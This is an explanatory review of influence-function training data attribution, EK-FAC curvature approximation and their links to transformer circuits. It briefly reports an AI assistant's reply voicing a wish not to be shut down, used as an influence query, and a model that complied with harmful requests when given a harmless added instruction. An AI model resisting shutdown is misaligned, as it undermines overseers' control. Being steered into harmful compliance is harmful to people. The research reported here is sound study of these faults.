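# Linking influential training examples to internal mechanisms in large language models

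## The chain from training example to weights to prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers explain its outputs in two main ways. In training data attribution, they estimate which training examples made a given output more or less likely. In mechanistic interpretability, they work out which parts of the trained network compute the output. The two fields developed mostly separately. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the fields use much the same techniques under different names. They also suggested future work on how a model's neurons come to encode patterns in the training data. Several groups have since tried to combine the fields to establish which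 examples produced which internal part, and whether that part carries the examples' effect on what the model writes.

### Weights, loss and gradients

A network's weights are the numbers it uses to multiply and combine the signals passing through it. A small research model may have 14 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked with models of up to 52 billion in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

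One training example is usually one sequence of text. At each position in the sequence, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss measures how poor these predictions are, and it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased by a tiny amount while the others stayed fixed. In a training step, the computer calculates the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch, starting from the updated weights.

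A training example can affect the finished model only by changing its weights. The final weights are the starting values plus the sum of all the training steps, with no record of which example changed what. Later steps can reinforce an example's contribution or undo it. Because every text passes through the same weights, a step on one text changes the predictions on others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which a training example and another text have gradients that point in similar directions, so a step on the example also lowers the loss on the other text. Influence functions, the main tool of training data attribution, refine this comparison of gradients, and an approximation called EK-FAC makes them practical to compute for large models.

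### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, and most interpretability researchers use the account of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At every position in the text, the model has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream works as a communication channel between layers. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting representation plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and researchers can study these contributions one by one.

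The components that write to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier positions it reads from, or "attends to", and others determine what information it moves. MLP layers consist of many simple units called neurons and transform what the stream already holds at each position separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, alternates the two kinds of component through 96 layers. Barez and colleagues describe a tendency for heads to route information and for MLP layers to transform it and often retrieve stored facts, but there are exceptions.

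A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-studied one contains an induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit makes "sat" the likely next token, which requires two heads in different layers.

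The earlier head is a previous-token head. At the first "sat", it reads the position just before and adds what is in effect a label to the stream, recording that the previous token was "cat". The induction head is in a later layer and acts at the second "cat". It searches the earlier text for a position whose label matches the current token, finds the first "sat", and copies that token forward, which raises its probability as the next word. Once the model has written "sat", the same two heads find "on", so the phrase repeats. A single layer cannot do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until a head has moved it there.

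Induction heads follow the same procedure on repeated strings of completely random tokens, and Olsson and colleagues use such strings to define them. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, which researchers quantify as a prefix-matching score, and its output must make that token more likely. In the models Olsson and colleagues trained, the heads appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which was 1 or 2 percent of the way through for the large models. The stretch of training in which a component appears is its formation window.

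A head that attends to the right place might still have no effect on the output. Researchers check this with ablation, which means running the model with the component's contribution set to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average, and seeing which behaviour gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They did no ablations on their full-scale models, so the evidence there remained correlational. Barez and colleagues distinguish a necessary component, without which the behaviour collapses, from a sufficient one, which preserves the behaviour when everything else is removed. Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen components of the same size, because removing any part of a model tends to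 make it slightly worse.

Researchers can also cut a single route between components. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports such an experiment on a small two-layer model that solved its task with 99.99 percent accuracy. Blocking the first-layer heads' direct route to the output, while leaving intact what they passed to the second layer, lowered accuracy only to 99.98 percent. The first-layer heads therefore contributed almost entirely through the induction heads in the second layer. This experiment traces a route through a finished model, whereas the route from a training example to a prediction begins much earlier, during training.

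### Three causal claims

Put together, the pieces form a chain. An example changes the weights, the weights form components, and the components produce the prediction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes the same sequence as running from data through model mechanism to behaviour, and observes that earlier research on data and behaviour typically treated the model in between as a black box. People who talk about the chain can mean three different things:

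- The data claim: without this example, the behaviour would differ.
- The weights claim: without these weights, the behaviour fails.
- The pathway claim: the example affected the behaviour through these weights.

Researchers test the data claim directly by counterfactual retraining, in which they train the model again without the example and compare the two models. They nearly always remove groups of examples, because one sequence out of a large corpus rarely makes a measurable difference. They test the weights claim by ablation, which needs only the finished model. Positive results on both tests do not establish the pathway claim.

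Suppose that exactly one sentence in the training data states an invented fact, that the village of Tarnholm lies on the river Wexe, and that the trained model completes "Tarnholm lies on the river" with "Wexe". A model retrained without the sentence no longer gives that answer, so the data claim is true. Suppose also that one attention head carries the village's name from where it appears to the end of the prompt, where an MLP layer uses it to look up the river. Ablating that head removes the answer, so the weights claim is true of the head. But the head carries names forward in thousands of other sentences about other places, and it acquired that function from them long before training reached the Tarnholm sentence. The pathway claim is false of the head, because the sentence changed the MLP layer instead.

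Copying components from the model trained with the sentence into the model trained without it would show the difference. Copying the head still leaves the second model unable to name the river, but in this idealised case copying the MLP weights enables it to. In real models, a training step moves practically every weight at least a little, so the question is usually what share of an example's effect runs through a given component. As in the swap, evidence for a pathway claim has to vary the example's effect on the component while holding its effect on the rest of the network fixed, and neither retraining nor ablation does that alone.

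The word "through" is also ambiguous when a circuit has several stages. Chen, Luo and Pan introduced a method for scoring training examples by their effect on a single component. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), they point out that an example can also act on a component indirectly, by changing something upstream of it. A text might strengthen the previous-token head and leave the induction head's own weights nearly unchanged. The induction head would then work better because its input had improved. The text's effect on the output would pass through the induction head's activity, but not through a change in its weights. The method counts only the direct effect on the component's own weights. Adding up influence along the whole path introduces a good deal of noise, by their account, and cannot separate what an example did to the previous-token head from what reached it by way of the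 induction head.

A common cause can produce the same false impression. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility against their own hypothesis. The window in which induction heads form may be when a model first becomes able to combine layers, which would permit induction heads and several other mechanisms at once. Training examples that bring that moment forward would then improve both the induction heads and in-context learning, but part of the improvement in learning would not come from the heads.

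### What each field supplies, and why people want the link

Training data attribution provides claims about data. Grosse and colleagues frame its central question as a counterfactual about how the model's behaviour would change if a given sequence were added to the training set. They call their approach top-down because it starts from what the model does. Mechanistic interpretability provides claims about weights and works from the bottom up. Zhang and colleagues compare the basic experiment in attribution, where researchers remove a training example and retrain the model, with the one in interpretability, where they remove a component and rerun the model. The experiments are similar, but the example is removed before the weights are learned and the component afterwards.

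Research in each field also mostly leaves out the half of the chain that the other studies. Chen and colleagues call most interpretability research static because it describes what a circuit computes but not the data that produced it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same criticism. On the attribution side, Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, because the method describes only small changes around the model's final weights. They also treated the attention weights as fixed and computed influence only through the MLP layers. This approach would probably find the right pathway for the Tarnholm sentence, but for a text that helped build an induction head, it could not detect any effect on the head's own weights.

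The practical reason to trace this chain is to repair models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for data attribution, lists debugging undesirable behaviour among the field's main uses, and the results so far are encouraging. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found a fault in OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. After a late stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit, though it refused the same request without one. They ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely each matched the change in behaviour, and found pairs in which the preferred answer was the harmful one. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 63 percent, and retraining with the preferred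 and rejected answers swapped in those pairs cut them by 78 percent. Developers do similar work on a larger scale. *No Second Run* (2026) describes AI agents that trace odd patterns in a model's output back to faults in data preparation, such as badly cleaned configuration files, with humans approving each fix.

Neither repair required knowing which weights were at fault. A data claim was enough, and may remain enough for many faults. A pathway claim would help where the data claim leaves the nature of the fault unclear. For example, the mislabelled pairs may have built a new mechanism for complying, or they may have taught the model to switch on one that other data had already built. In the second case, the mechanism survives the repair, and a different trigger could activate it. Knowing the pathway would also help predict side effects, since the examples behind a faulty component may also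 support a useful one. Chen and colleagues want to go further and choose training data to encourage or suppress particular mechanisms as they form. If a model is too expensive to retrain, the pathway would indicate which weights to edit. However, Barez and colleagues warn that even correctly locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, because the rest of the network can also affect what an edit does.

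## Scoring training examples with EK-FAC influence functions

Measuring the effect of each training example by retraining a large model would take far too much compute. Influence functions use gradients to estimate this effect from the finished model alone. The technique comes from 1970s robust statistics. Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues extended it to large language models in 2023. Chen and colleagues apply the same formula to the weights of a single attention head.

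### From one example to one score

The derivation starts from a small change to the training objective. Let $\theta$ be the list of all the model's weights, $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on example $z$, and $J(\theta)$ the average loss over the $N$ training examples. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ at which $J$ is lowest. Now give one example, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

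Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ to removing it. The best weights now depend on $\epsilon$, and the aim is to find how fast they move as $\epsilon$ leaves zero. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

As $\epsilon$ grows from zero, the example's term adds $\nabla L$ to the left side. The movement of the weights also changes $\nabla J$, at a rate that depends on the Hessian $H$. This is the matrix of curvature: for every pair of weights, it contains the rate at which the slope of the training loss along one weight changes as the other moves. The two changes must cancel for the sum to stay at zero, which gives the shift in the weights:

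$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

The inverse curvature determines how far the example's gradient moves the weights. In directions where the training loss rises steeply, even a tiny change in the weights increases the loss on the other data by more than it reduces the loss on the example, so the weights hardly move. A gradient of the same size moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

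The last step is to find what the shift does to the query. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the query's completion after its prompt. The gradient $\nabla f$ contains the effect of each weight on that number, so multiplying it by the shift and adding up gives the influence score:

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

A positive score means that another copy of the example would make the completion more likely. Researchers multiply the query's gradient by the inverse curvature, then take the dot product of the result with each candidate example's gradient, so they do the hardest part of the calculation once per query rather than once per example.

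A two-weight model shows how curvature affects influence. Its output is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its trained weights are $(3, 0.5)$. The training example and the query both have the input $(1,1)$, and the example's target is 4.5. The model predicts 3.5, which is 1 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient on the example is $(-1,-1)$, so a gradient step would raise both weights equally. Suppose the curvature is 10 along $w_1$, 1 along $w_2$, and zero between them, as could happen if $x_1$ tended to be much larger than $x_2$ in the training data. The weights then shift at rates of 0.1 and 1. Since the prediction rises by one for each unit of either weight, the influence on the prediction is $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$, with 91 percent of it through $w_2$. Without the curvature, the influence would be $1 + 1 = 2$, split evenly between the weights.

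The score is a rate of change, so it is accurate only for small $\epsilon$. In this model the exact change in the prediction is $1.1\epsilon/(1+1.1\epsilon)$, because the example has less effect as the prediction approaches its target. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the exact change is 0.0109, almost the same as the 0.011 implied by the score, but at $\epsilon = 1$ it is 0.52 rather than 1.1.

### What the score estimates in a real network

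The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither assumption holds for large networks. They have so many weights that many different settings fit the data equally well, and the curvature is zero along the directions that connect these settings, so $H$ has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss bottoms out, to save money or avoid overfitting. The curvature there can be negative in some directions, and the formula would then move the weights the wrong way.

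Practitioners therefore change the formula in two ways. They replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. A network's Hessian combines the bending of the loss as its outputs change with the bending of the outputs as its weights change, and $G$ leaves out the second kind by treating the outputs as if they responded to the weights in straight lines:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{J}_i^{\top} H_i^{\text{out}}\, \mathbf{J}_i$$

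Here $\mathbf{J}_i$ contains the response of each output on example $i$ to each weight, and $H_i^{\text{out}}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the losses in common use, including the one for language models, $G$ has no negative curvature. They then add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that none is zero. With $\theta^s$ for the weights at which training stopped, the score becomes

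$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^s)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

This looks like a patch to make the arithmetic work. But Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified a quantity that the damped formula does estimate, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimise

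$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs on training example $i$ have moved from their values when training stopped. It equals the loss at the new output minus a linear extrapolation of the loss from the old output. For a language model, minimising it is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The last term penalises movement of the weights.

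When $\epsilon$ is zero, $\theta^s$ minimizes the new objective no matter how early training stopped, because both penalties are zero there and, as Barez and colleagues note, neither can be negative. The earlier argument about cancelling changes then applies to this objective. Its curvature at $\theta^s$ is exactly $G+\lambda I$, because the part of the Hessian that $G$ leaves out is multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero there. For this reason, *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the damped formula the exact influence on a different object, rather than an approximation to the original one.

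The score estimates how the finished model would change if it fitted one example slightly better while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they are. Retraining without the example differs because it usually starts from random weights, can end at another of the many good solutions, and has no penalty keeping it near the original. If the first run stopped early, further training also improves the fit to all the other data, so much of the resulting change is unrelated to the missing example. Bae and colleagues separated these differences from two errors in the estimate itself, which come from linear extrapolation and from approximating the inverse. In most of the networks they tested, the errors were at least ten times smaller than the differences. For five image classifiers, influence scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but their correlation with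 retraining from scratch was erratic.

So the scores accurately measure a well-defined but local quantity, at least in small networks. Grosse and colleagues test their scores against the PBRF and leave open how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training.

Damping also affects how a score divides among the weights. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the two-weight model, treated as one layer, that is 0.55, which lowers the contributions from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.09 and 0.65, and the share through $w_2$ from 91 to 87 percent. With very heavy damping, every direction has nearly the same curvature, so the two weights again contribute about equally and the score becomes a plain comparison of gradients.

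### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

For a model with 52 billion weights, the curvature matrix has 52 billion rows and as many columns, so no computer can store it, let alone invert it. Earlier researchers mostly used LiSSA, an iterative method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the curvature until it converges on the required product. Every step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results can take thousands of steps, and the procedure must be repeated for each new query. EK-FAC, which stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, instead builds an approximate $G$ that takes little computation to invert because of its structure and can be reused for every query.

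EK-FAC first divides the curvature matrix into blocks, one for each weight matrix in the network, and sets the curvature between blocks to zero so that each block can be inverted separately. Each weight matrix is usually called a "layer", although a transformer's MLP layer contains two of them.

A single block is still enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. But the gradients within a layer have a simple form. For one token, the gradient for the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$ is the input's activation $a_i$ multiplied by $g_j$, the gradient with respect to that output. EK-FAC therefore summarises the layer with two much smaller matrices:

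$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$$

$A$ contains the average product of every pair of input activations, and $S$ contains the average product of every pair of output gradients. Both are covariance matrices without the means subtracted. Together they have 17 million entries in the example. The gradients are computed using next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions instead of the real ones, because the averages match $G$ only when the tokens are sampled this way.

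The older K-FAC method estimates the block by taking the Kronecker product of $A$ and $S$. This requires assuming that a layer's activations are statistically independent of its output gradients.

The correction starts from the eigenvectors of the two matrices. The eigenvectors of $A$ are patterns of input activity that are uncorrelated with one another, and those of $S$ are the same for output gradients. Each pairing of an input pattern with an output pattern defines one direction in which the layer's weights can move, and together the pairings cover all such directions. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues, which are the average squared strengths of the two patterns. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one, as the average squared gradient in that direction:

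$$\Lambda_{k} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Q_A\otimes Q_S)^{\top}\mathcal{D}\theta\big)_k^2\Big]$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors, $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, and $\mathcal{D}\theta$ is the layer's gradient. Suppose an input pattern and an output pattern each have a squared strength of 2 on half of all tokens and zero on the rest, so both average 1. K-FAC sets the curvature to 1, but the true value is 2 if the patterns always occur together and 0 if they never do. The corrected eigenvalue matches the true value in both cases.

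Inversion is now easy. The computer takes the query's gradient for the layer, arranged as a matrix $V$, re-expresses it in terms of the paired patterns, divides each entry by the curvature plus damping, and converts the result back:

$$Q_S\Big[\big(Q_S^{\top} V Q_A\big) \oslash (\Lambda+\lambda)\Big]Q_A^{\top}$$

The symbol $\oslash$ means entry-by-entry division, with $\Lambda$ arranged in the same shape as $V$. This is the same division by curvature that turned 1 into 0.1 or 1 in the two-weight model, applied to millions of directions at once.

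In a transformer, the gradient for a sequence is the sum of the gradients at its tokens, and these token gradients can be correlated. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, but measured $\Lambda$ from the gradients of whole sequences. For their largest model, they also had to split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each to save memory, which made the scores slightly less accurate.

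### What the approximation leaves out

Several groups have measured the error these shortcuts introduce, though only in small networks. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small images of handwritten digits, where they could still calculate the full Hessian. They then broke the error of plain K-FAC into its sources. In networks of depth eight, 58 percent of the error came from the uncorrected eigenvalues, and EK-FAC removes this part. Another 27 percent came from the shape of the paired patterns, which EK-FAC keeps, and 13 percent came from ignoring the links between layers. Replacing the Hessian with $G$ accounted for only 3 percent. Although ignoring the links between layers caused much less of the error than the uncorrected eigenvalues did, it reduced accuracy against retraining by about as much.

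Extra computing time cannot remove EK-FAC's remaining error, because the error comes from its assumptions. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reduced this error by using the EK-FAC answer as the starting point and guide for an iterative method, which produces a more accurate inverse after a few hundred further steps. They also found that directions with low curvature matter most for good scores. This fits the two-weight model, where nearly all the influence passes through the flatter direction. Stopping an iterative method too early acts as extra damping and distorts these directions most.

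Besides simplifying the curvature, Grosse and colleagues held the attention weights, token embeddings and normalisation settings fixed. They acknowledge that this probably missed some influence, but the remaining MLP layers contain most of a transformer's weights, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied EK-FAC to attention weights as well, and found that MLP weights contributed proportionally more to the estimates. They suggest that analysts of large models can concentrate on the MLP layers. That is reasonable advice for tracing facts, but it does not help identify which texts trained an attention head.

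Bao and colleagues also extended the method to fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a narrower set of data. Their formula inverts the curvature twice, once to estimate how a pretraining example shifts the pretrained weights and once to estimate how that shift changes the fine-tuned weights. To connect the two stages, they assume that fine-tuning penalized moving away from the pretrained weights, and they add this penalty to the objective after the fact.

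Even if the inverse takes little compute, scoring still requires the gradient of every candidate text. Calculating these for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried preselecting the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with each query, but this misses influential texts that are worded differently. For most of their experiments, they instead compressed the gradients of many queries to fit in memory together, and scored millions of unfiltered sequences against all the queries in one pass.

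### Dividing a score among layers and tokens

Because EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, each score is a sum with one term per layer:

$$I_f(z_m) \approx -\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\ell f^{\top}\,(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\ell L(z_m)$$

The subscript $\ell$ marks the part for one layer, and $\hat G_\ell$ is that layer's EK-FAC block. Grosse and colleagues call this separation by layer the silver lining of the approximation. The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so each layer's term can be split further by token, giving a grid that shows how much each layer contributes to the score at each position.

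The split by layer cannot establish a pathway claim. For example, a large entry for layer 30 does not show that the training example taught the model something in that layer.

The clean division depends on EK-FAC ignoring the links between layers. In the two-weight model, suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to be large together in the training data, so that the curvature between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is 2 instead of zero. Raising $w_2$ now worsens many other predictions, and a small decrease in $w_1$ corrects them. The exact contributions become $-0.17$ for $w_1$ and $1.33$ for $w_2$. If the two weights belonged to different layers, EK-FAC would still give 0.1 and 1 because it ignores the link. The total would be nearly right, at 1.1 instead of 1.17, but $w_1$ would appear to help the prediction when its change actually hurts it.

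Hong and colleagues show that the deleted terms measure how similarly two layers' weights move the model's outputs. In their networks, these links between layers grew much stronger with depth. However, other theoretical work proves that in networks with at most one hidden layer, the links become negligible as the number of possible outputs grows. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, but Hong and colleagues caution that nobody has shown the same for deep networks.

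A layer's share also shows where the weights would change, but not which other components the effect depends on. In the Tarnholm example, the attention head that carries the village's name forward would receive no share because its weights stay the same, even though the model can't give the answer without it.

Each layer's term only predicts what would happen if researchers applied the change to that layer alone. To support a claim about a pathway, they would need to run that experiment.

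Token-level scores also need careful interpretation, because the gradient at one token depends on all the preceding tokens, through the activations, and on all the predictions from that point on, through the output gradients. If attention heads gather the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may receive a large score even though removing it would make little difference. The score also falls on the token before the one being predicted. For a query about the first president of the United States, the highlighted word in an influential text is often "President", because the next word is "George".

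Grosse and colleagues therefore tried estimating the effect of erasing a single token instead. For the query "Water is composed of", the simple split gave a high score to the uninformative word "of" in the most influential text. The erasure method picked out "water" among the words the model read and "hydrogen" among those it had to predict.

### Results in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four pretrained language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied influence functions to models with at most 300 million parameters. Each training example was a sequence of 512 tokens, and for most experiments they scored at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the training data.

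The researchers first checked the scores against the PBRF in several small networks and in the 810-million-parameter model, where they approximated the PBRF with a long run of further training. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as the far slower LiSSA did, and both did better than comparing gradients directly. One query paired the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". Of the 50 highest-scoring sequences among 100,000, 36 contained a key term from the query when the researchers used EK-FAC, and 10 did when they compared gradients directly. The top result from the direct comparison was about damaged and written-off cars. These checks tested only total scores, so they don't directly support the way EK-FAC divides a score among layers.

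The scores were heavy-tailed, with a few sequences scoring far above the rest. For the queries tested on the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence. The authors consider this measure crude because it ignores negative scores, and they suspect that it understates the concentration.

Even so, no single sequence explained an output. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. Among eight queries they examined closely on the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The top results for famous quotations contained the quotation, but the top result for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, plausibly because the line occurs so often that another copy adds little.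 This suggests looking for large groups of texts when tracing a component back to its sources.

The influential texts resembled the query in different ways depending on the size of the model. When an AI assistant's reply expressed a wish not to be shut down, the top sequences for the smallest model merely shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". The top sequences for the largest model included a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

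Averaged over 50 queries, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest. Individual kinds of query differed:

| Query | Where influence was concentrated |
|---|---|
| Simple facts and memorised quotations | Upper layers |
| Mathematics, programming and translation | Middle layers |
| Role-play | Middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers |

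The researchers then repeated the search using only a third of the layers at a time. Searches using the lower or upper third tended to return texts that shared words with the completion. Those using the middle third tended to return texts on the same theme, and for the inflation query the top result was a list of economic indicators that never mentioned the Consumer Price Index. The smallest model showed roughly similar patterns, but less consistently, and showed none for mathematics and code. These findings may indicate where different kinds of learning take place, but they rest entirely on the layer split, and the researchers did not alter any layer to confirm them.

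"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that texts influenced a query only when the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the completion. It tested this with artificial training sentences about an invented country. "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" strongly influenced a query in the same order. With the name first, the influence was much weaker, and it stayed the same when the words about the presidency were deleted, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The paper suggests that a transformer's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the words it is about to predict. A sentence in the reverse order would therefore update the wrong layers for the query. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only the text and measured only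 estimated influence, so it did not test what the layers do or how actual training on these sentences would change the model.

The word-order result also illustrates a more general difficulty, which is that influence functions only describe changes near the final weights. Real training might produce generalisation across word orders that they cannot detect, just as they would miss a circuit forming. Grosse and colleagues give a more specific reason why they would miss the formation of induction heads. The Gauss-Newton matrix treats the model's outputs as changing linearly with the weights, which excludes any learning that depends on several weight matrices changing together.

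For example, suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, both zero. Raising either weight alone changes nothing, so the gradient of the output is zero and every training example has zero influence, even though raising both would change the output. The two heads of an induction circuit are in a similar position early in training, because the label that the previous-token head writes is of little use until another head uses it to direct its attention.

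Even when the calculation includes the attention weights, a text that was crucial in building the circuit can score close to zero. This happens if, by the end of training, the model predicts the text so easily that its gradient is close to zero.

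## How well influence scores match the effect of changing the data

An influence score predicts the effect of a change to the training data, so researchers can test it without looking inside the model. They have used three standards of accuracy, and a method can do well on one and badly on another:

- Agreement with the response function: the score matches how the finished model would change after a small, penalised adjustment towards one example (the PBRF).
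- Agreement with retraining: when researchers remove high-scoring examples and train again, the behaviour changes as the scores predicted.
- Retrieval: the highest-scoring texts have the property that the query depends on, such as stating the fact it asks for.

Only retraining tests the data claim directly. Retrieval takes much less compute, but it doesn't change the data. A keyword search could find the sentence about Tarnholm and the river Wexe even if the model had learned nothing from it.

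### Agreement with a more exact calculation

Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the response function. Bao and colleagues checked the more basic requirement that EK-FAC should rank texts in the same order as a slower, more exact solution of the same formula. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 1.6 million attention and MLP weights, and scored 500 training texts for each of ten queries. The reference method, an iterative one called conjugate gradient, took about 15 minutes per query. EK-FAC took under four seconds per query, after 70 minutes of estimating the curvature.

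EK-FAC had a rank correlation of 0.612 with the reference, compared with 0.219 for a direct comparison of gradients. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. Leaving out the attention weights lowered the EK-FAC correlation to 0.523. Bao and colleagues conclude that attention weights contribute only 14.5 percent of the total influence, although they make up a quarter of the weights analysed.

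That percentage appears to be the relative drop from 0.612 to 0.523, which does not measure how much of a text's influence passes through the attention weights. If the attention weights added the same large amount to every text's score, leaving them out would not change the ranking. The experiment does suggest that MLP weights alone give a usable ranking in a very small model.

### Retraining and the noise between runs

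Basu, Pope and Feizi reported at the start of the decade that influence functions could not accurately predict the effect of removing one example and retraining a deep network. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call this test noisy rather than broken. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Each run is one draw from a distribution of possible models, and removing an example shifts that distribution. In a large dataset, the shift from one example is tiny compared with the variation between runs.

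Suppose that removing one example lowers the log-probability of a completion by 0.001 on average, and that the log-probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. To measure the difference with a standard error of half its size, researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. If they removed 100 such examples and the effects added up, the difference would be 0.1, and eight runs of each kind would be enough. But effects do not always add up. For example, if two texts state the same fact, removing either one may have little effect while the other remains.

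Researchers often use the linear datamodelling score, which they compute by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data and checking how well an attribution method ranks the subsets by their average effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that an average can hide an important change. In a small artificial regression task, removing one example moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. They also used influence functions to pick out images of handwritten digits whose removal would make a classifier's output vary less, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Researchers who report an example's influence should therefore specify whether it changes the model's typical behaviour or its consistency between runs.

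The same work gives a theoretical reason to trust the scores somewhat more than the original derivation allows. Under certain assumptions, methods that differentiate through a long training run converge to influence functions even if the loss has no single lowest point. However, the experiments used only small networks and no language models.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested influence scores by retraining language models. They fine-tuned a model, scored every fine-tuning example for its influence on 50 test questions, and removed the highest-scoring examples. Then they fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining examples, five times for each condition. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples chosen at random or by comparing gradients directly.

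One test used a model with 7 billion parameters and 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. Accuracy was 57 percent after researchers removed 2,000 examples at random, 43 percent after they removed 2,000 chosen by comparing gradients, and 38 percent after they removed 2,000 chosen by EK-FAC influence scores. When they removed 500 examples, the corresponding figures were 61, 55 and 51 percent. This is good evidence that the scores identify groups of examples that matter. The removals also affected whether the answers were right, although the formula only predicts changes in a continuous quantity such as log-probability.

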